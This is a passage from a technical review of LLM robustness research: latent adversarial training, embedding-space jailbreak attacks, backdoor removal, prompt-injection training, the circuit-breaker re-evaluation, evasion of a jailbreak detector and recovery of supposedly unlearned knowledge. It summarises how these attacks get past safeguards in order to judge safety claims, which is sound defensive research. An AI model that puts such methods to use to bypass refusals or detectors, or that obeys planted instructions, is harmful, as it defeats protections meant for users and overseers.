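A larger ball wouldn't have closed the gap. Hu and colleagues set ε to infinity for both DAT and CAT to avoid tuning it, so only the number of optimisation steps limited the shift. This also makes the result a useful test of the second premise, because the ball around a prompt then contains every other prompt with the same number of tokens. CAT still failed against 88% of requests in the diffusion attack. A prompt can therefore lie inside the ball without the training having prepared the model for it, because the optimiser visits only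 a few points on the way from each training prompt to a shift that works. The infinite ball also makes the first premise false, since it contains harmless prompts that the model shouldn't refuse.

The choice of training prompts mattered a great deal. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on one effective diffusion prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46% of diffusion attacks. Training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour raised this to 78%. Training on the 16 least effective gave only 39%, although the model complied with harmless requests equally often in both cases.

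They also proved a bound for this approach. Let η be the average total variation distance between the real prompts that lead to a harmful response and the ones the diffusion model generates, which is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. If the loss never exceeds M, the average loss on real prompts differs from the average on generated ones by at most 2Mη. The theorem doesn't provide a value for η, and estimating it would require knowing the true distribution of harmful prompts. Unlike ε, though, η measures how well the training prompts represent those the model will receive.

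Backdoors provide the best evidence that LAT can protect against inputs nobody has found. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model by training it to respond to a secret trigger, such as a particular string. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers, and trained them without the triggers, using a separate set of harmful texts as targets for the optimiser. A scoring model rated each model's answers when the trigger was present. For one backdoor, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. LAT raised the score for all five, with little effect on answers when no trigger was present.

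In these experiments, the developers knew roughly what the hidden behaviour would look like. Casper and colleagues did not know what behaviour to target when they tried to remove backdoors from Llama-2-7B-chat, and their results were less consistent. Against the same backdoors, LAT did better than shifting the input embeddings on one dataset and worse on another. In some configurations, both methods made a backdoor stronger. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that an untargeted search did about as well as a targeted one against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. The direction of the search therefore matters as well as its radius.

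### A theory of why embedding shifts help

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first mathematical account of why training on shifted embeddings could protect against attacks on the input. Fu and Wang study a transformer with one layer of linear attention, which is much simpler than an LLM. Its prompt consists of N solved examples of a linear rule and one unsolved example, which the model has to solve.

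During training, an adversary shifts the embeddings of the solved examples by up to ε each. At test time, the attacker changes the inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, which is meant to resemble adding a harmful suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. If these stay the same, a larger ε lowers the bound.

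The effect depends on the fourth power of ε, so it is very small until ε is close to σ_min. If σ_min is 1, a radius of ε = 0.05 raises the denominator from 1 to 1.000006, while a radius of 1 doubles it. The bound therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't predict its size in a real model. The proof also assumes that the data are Gaussian, that training starts from a special set of parameters, and that it minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself.

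More importantly for the distance proxy, the set-up makes both premises true by construction. The right answer depends only on the linear rule and the unsolved example, so shifting the solved examples cannot change it. And because the inputs are continuous and the embedding is a linear map, small changes to the input make only small changes to the embedding. A change of length ρ in the input moves an embedding by at most σ_max × ρ, where σ_max is the map's largest singular value. In language, however, replacing one token with another is a jump to a different embedding, and it can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The theory explains how a ball could help if the premises held, but it gives no reason to think they hold for text.

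Fu and Wang also tested CAT on six language models, with ε set to 0.05. It reduced the success of nearly all attacks, but every model became less useful. An automatic judge compared the models' answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older reference model. Before CAT, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each won 91% of these comparisons. Afterwards, Mistral-7B won 16% and Qwen2.5-7B won 77%. Because their theory favours embedding matrices with similar singular values, Fu and Wang added a penalty for uneven singular values. This raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 37% to 65%, with slightly weaker protection, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 46% to 30%.

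### A comparison on prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent should respond as it would have if nobody had planted anything. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for efficient ways to train against such attacks. In October 2026, they reported a test of embedding shifts on Llama-3.1-8B.

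They added ten artificial embeddings to each planted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words like "the" and "of". An optimiser then adjusted these ten for five or ten steps to make the model obey the instruction, and training taught the model to ignore it. The researchers tried three positions for the artificial embeddings:

| Training | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps |
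|---|---|---|
| Scattered through the instruction | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| At the end of the instruction | 4.4% | 2.2% |

The untrained model obeyed the planted instructions in 98.1% of cases, so all six versions greatly reduced that rate. But training on simple fixed texts, without optimisation, lowered it to 1.8%. More steps made the embedding versions safer but less capable. The version with ten steps between sentences scored 25.9% on a difficult knowledge exam, against 46.7% for the model trained on fixed texts. Chen and colleagues therefore used text attacks in the rest of their work, and added that real attackers supply text, not arbitrary embeddings.

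This result covers only one model and one training loss, and the method adds free embeddings to the prompt instead of searching a ball around it. The test also used only fixed attack texts, the kind of attack that training on fixed texts handles best. When an attacker could adapt and try up to 800 texts per case, attacks on the model trained on fixed texts succeeded 89.1% of the time. The study doesn't report how the six embedding versions did against such an attacker, so they might have compared better. Still, the result shows that training on embeddings found by search isn't automatically better than training on a handful of ordinary texts.

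### Citing a LAT result in a safety argument

If a developer reports that a model kept refusing under all shifts of up to ε, it doesn't follow that the model will refuse every rewording of the prompts it trained on. Rewordings may lie outside the ball, and the results for CAT with an infinite radius show that they can defeat the model even when they lie inside it. The developer's report also doesn't establish that the model is safe within the ball. If an optimiser takes ten steps and finds no failure, we know only that those ten steps don't lead to one, which is weaker than the digit classifier's mathematical guarantee.

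The developer can cite the measured attack success rate for each type of attack on that model. These rates are often low, and for suffixes and random variations they are much lower than before the training. The developer also needs to report how often the model complies with borderline harmless requests, since a model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Claims about natural-language attacks need to be tested on natural prompts from a source that the training didn't use, and claims about resistance to steering vectors or unbounded embedding attacks need separate tests.

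LAT can also support a claim that training has weakened a hidden behaviour whose trigger nobody knows, provided the developers can describe the behaviour well enough to give the optimiser a target. Sheshadri and colleagues had the triggers, so they could use them to measure whether the behaviour had weakened. A developer without the trigger can't do this and has to argue that the backdoor resembles those on which the method has worked.

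## What does an embedding-space attack show about real text?

A successful embedding-space attack shows that someone who has a model's weights can make it produce an unwanted output. It doesn't show that a user could get the same output by typing, because the vectors that work usually don't match any text. Researchers have nevertheless used such attacks to test how well models resist harmful prompts and whether models have lost knowledge.

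### What the attacker controls

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of embedding-space attacks. The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises some of its input vectors until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. Once a reply has begun that way, the model tends to carry on. The vectors may move any distance, whereas most versions of adversarial training limit how far they can move. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the attack made the model begin by agreeing every time, after fewer than nine passes through the model on average.

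The optimised vectors almost never match the embedding of a real token. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so its input embeddings are about 128,000 isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The optimiser moves continuously through that space, and nothing constrains it to stop at one of those points.

Replacing an optimised vector with the nearest token can destroy its effect. Suppose a vocabulary has tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model's score for the unwanted reply is ten times the second coordinate:

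| Input vector | Distance from the optimised vector | Score for the unwanted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised vector (0.9, 0.5) | 0 | 5 |
| Token (1, 0) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Token (0, 1) | 1.03 | 10 |

Replacing the optimised vector with the nearest token removes the whole effect, but the token twice as far away has a stronger effect than the vector itself. So if an attack stops working after it is converted to the nearest token, some other text might still work.

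### Three conclusions people draw

A successful attack might seem to support any of these conclusions:

- The model can produce the behaviour.
- Someone who holds the weights can obtain the behaviour.
- Some text can obtain the behaviour.

A successful attack proves that the model can produce the output, but not that the content came from the model, because the optimiser may have put that content into the embedding vectors.

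The conclusion about people who hold the weights also follows directly, provided they know what output to aim for, but they have more effective options than an embedding attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's score on a knowledge exam. The three most effective kinds of fine-tuning reached average harmfulness scores of 0.81 to 0.84 out of 1. The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

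Showing that real text can elicit the same content as an embedding-space attack requires separate evidence. For safety, it matters whether text that doesn't already contain the content can elicit it, since a user can nearly always paste in a passage and get the model to repeat it.

One reason for doubt is that an optimised vector, unlike text, depends on the model's arbitrary choice of coordinates. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares two models whose internal states differ by a rotation Q but which give the same output for every text, so a text attack works equally well on both. The first model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its state for text x and w is a fixed vector. Adding δ to the state changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. The most effective δ of a given length points along w, so its effect on the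 second model, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, this fraction averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/64, and the attack pushes the second model's output the wrong way half the time.

Real models behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 input vectors against one language model at a time, then applied them to other models with the same number of dimensions. The vectors mostly had no effect, except between models whose representations were already closely aligned. Text attacks optimised on pairs of vision-language models transferred much better to other such models, though success rates ranged from 0 to 100%.

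Even so, a model that resists embedding attacks might also tend to resist text attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Versions that revealed more of this knowledge under embedding attacks also tended to reveal more under the best of five text attacks. But most of these versions were successive checkpoints from eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. The correlations were weaker for secret text attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Among nine models tested for refusal of harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between the success of embedding attacks and that of the same kinds of text attack, though nine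 models are too few to rule one out. Embedding attacks can therefore help testers choose which models to test harder with text, but they can't replace those tests.

### Recovering "forgotten" knowledge

In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used 55 questions with short answers:

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
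|---|---|
| Original model, one try | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one try | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling combined | 38.2% |

The last three rows count a question as answered if any of several responses is right, but the original model was scored on a single response, so the attack's apparently near-complete recovery may be overstated. Sampling did almost as well without optimised vectors, and it is better evidence of what users could obtain because its prompts were ordinary text.

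The best evidence that the model still held some knowledge came from a different test, in which Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on a quarter of the questions, then used it on the rest and drew out 28.6% of the answers. The vectors can't have contained the answers to questions they weren't optimised on, but with many tries, some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

They also attacked models that had been trained on facts about invented authors, from a test set called TOFU, and then supposedly made to forget them. The overlap between the models' responses and the correct answers rose from 0.28 or less to at least 0.49. To interpret this rise, we need to know how much overlap the attack would produce in a model that was never trained on those authors.

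Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, counted how many free vectors it took to make Llama-2 produce the correct text about an author. The attack worked even on a model that had never learned about the authors, using 3.07 vectors on average. It took 2.95 for a model that had learned about them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods. None of the differences was statistically significant.

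They then made models produce strings of random characters, which no training data would contain. One free vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for over 400. Ten-token text prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible 400-character strings. With 94 possible characters, there are about 2^2,600 such strings. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are only about 2^170 ten-token prompts, and each leads to a single reply if the model always picks the most likely next token. Ten free vectors in a model of this size contain 40,960 adjustable numbers, more than enough to store the string itself.

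Chen and colleagues conclude that embedding-space attacks can't be used to audit unlearning. This is convincing for attacks optimized to produce the answer itself. It is less convincing for the attacks by Schwinn and colleagues, who optimized only for a neutral opening such as "Sure, the answer is" and tested some of their vectors on new questions.

Better scores on new questions can have other causes too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes an optimised text prefix that raised a base model's score on a hazardous biology exam from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers optimised the prefix on only seven questions, so it probably didn't contain the facts for the whole exam and may have helped the model use what it already knew, although they concluded that it had injected knowledge. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), adding random vectors after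 the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 17.2 percentage points when the prompt used a chat format that the model hadn't been trained on. Random vectors contain no mathematics, so the gain must have come from making better use of existing abilities.

*Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) examined image generators trained to forget a concept, such as van Gogh's style. In every region of prompt embeddings it sampled, it found a nearby embedding that brought the concept back. Finding such an embedding near an ordinary prompt is therefore no sign that the prompt itself would bring the concept back.

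### The dispute over circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt harmful output directly, whatever input led to it. Their method retrains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the internal states it used to. Let h₀ be the original model's state and h the retrained model's state for the same text. The training uses two losses:

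- On harmful texts, max(0, cos(h, h₀)).
- On ordinary texts and refusals, ‖h − h₀‖.

If the cosine similarity for a harmful text is 0.8, the penalty is 0.8. The penalty reaches zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one, and pushing the states further apart doesn't reduce it further. At step t of T, the disruption loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the loss for preserving ordinary behaviour has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. Training therefore starts with disruption alone and gradually shifts weight to preserving ordinary behaviour, until the two are weighted equally.

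The method assumes that a state far from the original can no longer support the harmful reply, and that a state close to the original keeps the model's ordinary abilities. The first assumption is less certain, because Nastase and Merlo found vectors almost at right angles that carried much the same usable information. The training also covers only the states that its own texts produce, and an embedding attack can produce others.

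In the first tests, success rates fell sharply for every attack tried, including an embedding attack, with less than a 1% loss on tests of general ability. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) then repeated the embedding attack with a better optimiser and starting point in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They also generated 20 responses per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

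| Attack | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prompts rewritten by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Embedding attack, first evaluation | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Embedding attack, improved | – | 57.2% | – | 51.7% |
| Improved, 20 responses per request | – | 100% | – | 100% |

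Part of the rise to 100% comes from counting an attack as successful if any of 20 responses is harmful, rather than judging a single response. If each response had an independent 9.6% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 20 would be harmful 87% of the time. Real responses to the same request aren't independent, so this calculation is only illustrative. But the improved attack still succeeded more than half the time with a single response, so the first evaluation had seriously underestimated the attack.

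The full attack also succeeded 100% of the time against three models without circuit breakers. Its success rate therefore doesn't distinguish protected models from unprotected ones or show how much circuit breakers help against text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks "unrealistically strong" for testing closed models, whose users can't supply their own vectors, but recommend them as a sanity check on claims of high robustness. Zou and colleagues had already called the attack "unrealistically strong" in their original paper.

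Zou and colleagues can fairly claim that circuit breakers greatly reduced the success of the text attacks they tried, with little loss of the models' abilities. The re-evaluation didn't repeat those attacks. But Zou and colleagues can't claim protection against the worst case, even though they had presented the embedding attack as a stand-in for it. Schwinn and Geisler showed that someone with the weights can get a harmful answer to every request in the test, which doesn't establish that a text attack would work. They mention that other evaluators were getting past circuit breakers with prompts written by hand, which is more relevant to closed models, but they give no success rate.

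Che and colleagues found that attacks on a model's weights or internal states can be much more effective than text attacks. They used circuit-breaker training to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice exam from 0.70 to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best of five text attacks raised the score to only 0.28, while the best attack on the weights or internal states raised it to 0.66.

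### Similar reasoning states, different answers

Attacks through ordinary inputs can also mislead anyone who relies on similarity. Latent reasoning models work through a problem in a short series of internal vectors instead of written steps. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked eight of these models by putting a few distracting tokens before mathematics problems, or by changing the pixels of images too slightly for most people to notice. Neither change altered what the correct answer was.

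They then measured the cosine similarity between a model's reasoning vectors for the clean and attacked versions of a question. As a baseline, they measured the average similarity between its vectors for different questions:

| Model and test | Clean and attacked versions | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| CODI, mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.7617 | 0.2752 |
| PCCoT, mathematics (MultiArith) | 0.7021 | 0.7262 |
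| SkiLa, images (MMVP) | 0.9777 | 0.9795 |

CODI's vectors for an attacked question are still much closer to those for the clean version than to those for other questions. SkiLa's are no closer to the clean version than to an unrelated question, so a similarity of 0.9777 is not evidence of shared meaning. A large component shared by all of SkiLa's vectors could explain why both similarities are high. Without the baseline of unrelated questions, SkiLa's reasoning would look far more stable than CODI's. The attack lowered SkiLa's accuracy from 69% to 2%.

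SkiLa's reasoning vectors had almost no influence on its answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with zeros, accuracy on clean questions fell only from 68.7% to 68.0%. In the text models, the vectors often mattered more, but similarity didn't predict how much. On GSM8K, CoLaR's vectors for attacked questions had a similarity of 0.89 to those for the clean versions, and inserting the attacked vectors into the clean questions lowered its accuracy from 27% to 1%. CODI's were less similar, at 0.76, but inserting them lowered accuracy less, from 56% to 33%.

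### What a certificate over a radius covers

If an attack finds no harmful vector near a prompt, a better attack might still find one. A robustness certificate removes this doubt by proving that the output stays the same for every vector within a given radius. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, derived one for a small classifier that flags toxic comments. The classifier reads the embeddings uₜ one at a time and updates a running state:

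xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ.

The attacker may shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and likewise for B. If ‖A‖ is below 1, no coordinate of the state can ever move by more than

δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

With ‖A‖ = 0.9, ‖B‖ = 2 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.002, however long the comment is. The comment is certified if every score the classifier could then give falls on the correct side of its threshold. Training the classifier to keep ‖A‖ below 1 raised the share of certified comments from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0% to 13% at δ = 0.002.

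Thapliyal introduces this ball as a model of synonyms and paraphrases, but the measured distances don't support that. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, and 0.001 only begins to reach synonyms. Thapliyal says these comparisons give a sense of scale and don't certify robustness to changes in actual tokens.

A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because distance between two texts is measured position by position. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Please tell me how to pick a lock" have different numbers of words, so their words don't line up. Even adding "please" to the start of a request moves every later word to a new position, where it is compared with a different word. A ball that covered every synonym would still miss most paraphrases. It might also include opposites, since "hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors, and the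 certificate would then guarantee the same verdict for both.

Thapliyal's other experiment shows that a detector can be robust to small embedding shifts but easily evaded by changes of wording. It used a separate jailbreak detector, which the proof doesn't cover. An embedding attack within a small radius lowered the detector's average score for 20 harmful prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675, and none escaped detection. But when the attacker replaced whole tokens in 30 plainly worded harmful requests, 93% escaped, and all of them did when the attacker had access to the detector's weights. Some replacements may have changed a request's meaning, in which case letting it through wasn't necessarily an error.

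## Does a change in representation show that a model has forgotten?

To test unlearning by distance, an evaluator compares the states that two models compute for the same inputs. One is the unlearned model, and the other is one of two references:

- The original model, as it was before unlearning. If the unlearned model's states are far from the original's, the evaluator concludes that it has forgotten.
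- A retrained model, which developers train from scratch without the data they want to remove. If the unlearned model's states are close to this model's, the evaluator concludes that it has forgotten.

Comparing an unlearned model with the original relies on completeness, the assumption that distant representations differ in meaning, while comparing it with a retrained model relies on soundness, the assumption that close representations share a meaning. Researchers often choose between the two based on how much computation they require. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, retraining an image classifier took about 78 hours, while the fastest unlearning methods took about half an hour. Retraining a large language model usually takes far too much computation, so the main study of language models below uses the original for comparison.

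### How the measures work

Suppose an evaluator gives n inputs to both models. Let X be a table with one row per input, holding the first model's state for that input, and let Y be the same for the second model. Subtract from each column its average. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture. Within each model, take the dot product of the centred states for every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table of how the inputs relate to each other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It never compares a state in one model directly with a state in the other, so it works even for models whose coordinates don't correspond.

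Xu and colleagues also use two measures based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of states varies most, then the direction in which the remaining variation is greatest, and so on.

- **PCA similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the two models' first principal directions at the same layer.
- **PCA shift** is the movement of the average state along the original model's first two principal directions. If the average moves by 3 along one and 4 along the other, it has moved a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. The mean PCA distance averages this figure over all layers.

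These measures can disagree. If unlearning adds the same vector to every state, CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts the averages first, but the PCA shift can be large. If half the states move one way and the other half move the same distance the opposite way, the average doesn't change, so the PCA shift is zero, but CKA may fall.

PCA similarity depends on a single direction out of thousands. Delisle and Tan found that in models with massive activations, one direction can account for nearly all the variance. That direction may have little to do with what the text is about. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Xu and colleagues interpret a similarity of −1 as a reversal, but unless something fixes the sign, −1 and 1 describe the same axis.

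### Image classifiers that only seem to forget

The case for looking inside a model is that its answers can change while almost everything behind them stays the same. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers removed 100 randomly chosen classes with nine methods and compared the results with a retrained model. They measured CKA on three other image collections, and the last column gives the range:

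| Model | Accuracy on removed classes | Accuracy on other classes | CKA with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.818–0.898 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 76.0% | 1 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 0.845–0.916 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.083–0.102 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each removed image the most likely label among the remaining classes. It scored almost perfectly on accuracy, but it brought the model's states only 0.02 to 0.03 closer to the retrained model's than they were before unlearning. Several methods scored about as well on accuracy when they could change only the final layer, so much of the apparent forgetting probably happened there. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to be wrong about the removed images, had the opposite problem and damaged everything else as well.

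All nine methods left the model closer to the original than to the retrained one, but this comparison is unfair. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model starts from new random ones, and two training runs can arrange their internal states differently even on the same data. A method should therefore not be expected to score 1.

*Erased, but Not Gone* measured how much lower the target should be. The researchers took ResNet-18, a smaller classifier trained on ten classes of object, and retrained it ten times without one of those classes. On images of the missing class, pairs of retrained models had an average CKA of only 0.80, and the original model scored 0.58 against them. The researchers then resampled the ten retrained models to estimate the normal range. All seven unlearning methods scored 0.63 or lower, outside that range, though most had cut accuracy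 on the removed class to zero.

The difference had a practical effect in at least some cases. The researchers trained each model on five images of the removed class and counted how many passes through them it needed to recognise at least 90% of new images of that class. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. A model unlearned with SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the removed class, needed only 25 to 35. Before this training, it had answered no better than a retrained model, but it still held something that helped it relearn.

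### Language models and knowledge that returns

Xu and colleagues looked for a similar link in language models. In their main experiments, they used gradient ascent to train Yi-6B to forget a set of scientific abstracts and program code. They then tested whether relearning, a brief round of further training, would restore the lost performance. After a single request to forget, accuracy on the chosen text fell from 78.9% to 65.4% at the lowest learning rate, but CKA with the original model stayed near 1 at every layer. Relearning restored most of the lost accuracy.

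They also sent the model 100 requests in a row, at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, but the PCA distance separated the two that would recover from the one that wouldn't, before anyone had tried relearning. In another run, accuracy was 0%. Reworded prompts, a jailbreak, five worked examples in the prompt and compression of the weights to four bits raised it to 0.03% at most, but relearning brought it back to 78.2%. An evaluator who relied on prompts would not have found that the model could recover.

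However, the large distance in the model that didn't recover showed that the model was broken, not that it had selectively forgotten anything. Its accuracy on text it was supposed to keep was also about zero, it solved no arithmetic problems, and it got 19.3% on a five-option common-sense test, where guessing gives 20%.

Relearning may also have added to the damage. In a shorter series of six requests at the highest learning rate, one method left the model with 77.0% accuracy on the text it was meant to forget, and relearning on that text lowered accuracy to 61.6%. Failure to recover at such settings is therefore weak evidence that the model had lost the knowledge.

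Successful recovery is also hard to interpret, because the researchers usually retrained the model on the text it was meant to forget and then tested it on that same text. Accuracy often ended up higher than before unlearning (80.8% compared with 78.9% in the first row above). Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reorganised the model's representations in a useful way, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model learned the text again.

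Relearning on unrelated data, which can't have taught the model the forgotten text, raised accuracy from 0% to 65.7%. But the original model scored 65.5% on text that was never meant to be forgotten, so the rise might reflect a return of general language ability. A model never trained on the forgotten text would have provided a control, as the retrained classifiers did in *Erased, but Not Gone*.

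The PCA distance is also hard to compare across settings. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the unlearning method that moved the model further was followed by more recovery. Gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56 and lowered accuracy to 0%, and relearning raised it to 77.2%. Negative preference optimisation produced a distance of 1.26, and accuracy recovered only from 20.6% to 43.6%. In Qwen3-14B, a distance of 25.9 went with an accuracy of 75.2%, so a model can move a long way by this measure and forget very little. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed relearning procedure and conclude that no single measure can show that removal is lasting.

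Xu and colleagues' most promising case used a method that changes only the parameters with the most influence on forgetting. In one run, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the text to be kept also fell considerably, by 14 percentage points. For this method, they report relearning only on retained or unrelated data. In an earlier run with gradient ascent, relearning on a tenth of the forgotten text raised accuracy from 0% to 67.3%, so the milder test doesn't settle whether the model has forgotten the text. They describe the forgetting as only "seemingly irreversible".

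### How CKA can fall when nothing is lost

A large change in CKA need not mean that any information has disappeared. Take four inputs, two from each of two classes, and a layer with a single coordinate. Before unlearning, the states are

X = (−1, −1, 1, 1),

and afterwards one of them has moved a long way:

Y = (−1, −1, 1, 101).

With one coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. The average of X is 0 and the average of Y is 25, so the centred lists are (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−26, −26, −24, 76). Their dot product is 26 + 26 − 24 + 76 = 104, and their sums of squares are 4 and 7,704. Therefore

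CKA = 104² / (4 × 7,704) ≈ 0.35.

CKA has fallen from 1 to 0.35, but a threshold at 0 still separates the classes perfectly. A classifier that read this layer before unlearning would give the same answers afterwards.

More inputs make the problem worse. Suppose there are n inputs, half at −1 and half at 1, and one of those at 1 moves off towards infinity. After centring and rescaling, Y approaches a list with 1 − 1/n in the place of that input and −1/n everywhere else. Its sum of squares is (n − 1)/n, its dot product with X is 1, and X has a sum of squares of n. CKA therefore approaches

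1 / (n × (n − 1)/n) = 1/(n − 1).

With 1,000 inputs, one outlier can reduce CKA to about 0.001 even if the other 999 states do not change. Language models do produce very large values, known as massive activations. If unlearning changed the size of these activations for a few inputs, CKA could drop sharply for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

The reverse can happen as well. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and four inputs have the states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate records something irrelevant, such as the format of the text, and the second records the fact to be forgotten. Now let unlearning set the second coordinate to 0 for every input. Nobody can read the fact from this layer any more, but

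CKA = 400² / (√(400² + 4²) × 400) ≈ 0.99995.

CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance, and a single fact may account for very little of that variance. For the same reason, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* warns that CKA is too insensitive to verify the removal of a single training example.

### When other tests disagree

*Erased, but Not Gone* also used a linear probe. The researchers froze each image classifier's internal layers and trained a new final layer on all the original images and labels, including the removed class. If the new layer can recognise that class, information about it is still easy to read from the states. All the unlearned models below had 0% or near-0% accuracy on the removed class before this test. CKA is again the average similarity to the retrained models on images of the removed class.

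| Model | CKA | Recognised by linear probe | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4% | – |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% | never (3 runs) |

The target for the probe is 45.1% rather than 0%, because a model that has never seen an aeroplane can still have features that help identify one. On the probe, SCRUB scored almost the same as a retrained model, but by CKA it was further from the retrained models than the unmodified original model was. POUR-P was among the closest by CKA and the furthest by the probe. The probe could identify the removed class from Amnesiac's internal states fairly well, yet Amnesiac did not relearn that class within the limit. SCRUB relearned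 it fastest, but had lost all the other classes by then.

The probe tests whether a simple classifier trained on plenty of labelled images can find the class, relearning measures how quickly the whole model can recover it from five images, and CKA compares the overall arrangement of the states. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, so distance as measured by CKA can't replace the probe or relearning.

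The result also depends on the layer. At the first three of the four depths compared in the same ResNet-18, even the original model scored about 0.9 against a retrained model, which leaves little room for unlearning to improve the score. The methods differed clearly only at the layer just before the output. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) reports a similar pattern in another type of image classifier, where unlearning mostly changed the later layers, more abruptly in one design than in another. An average over all layers can therefore make two models look alike even when they differ greatly in the later ones.

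Removing randomly chosen classes also hides differences. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, the original and retrained models had a CKA of 0.88 when classes were removed at random, probably because the remaining classes included similar objects that kept the same features in use. Removing the classes most similar to those in the test images instead moved the retrained model further from the original and made the test more demanding.

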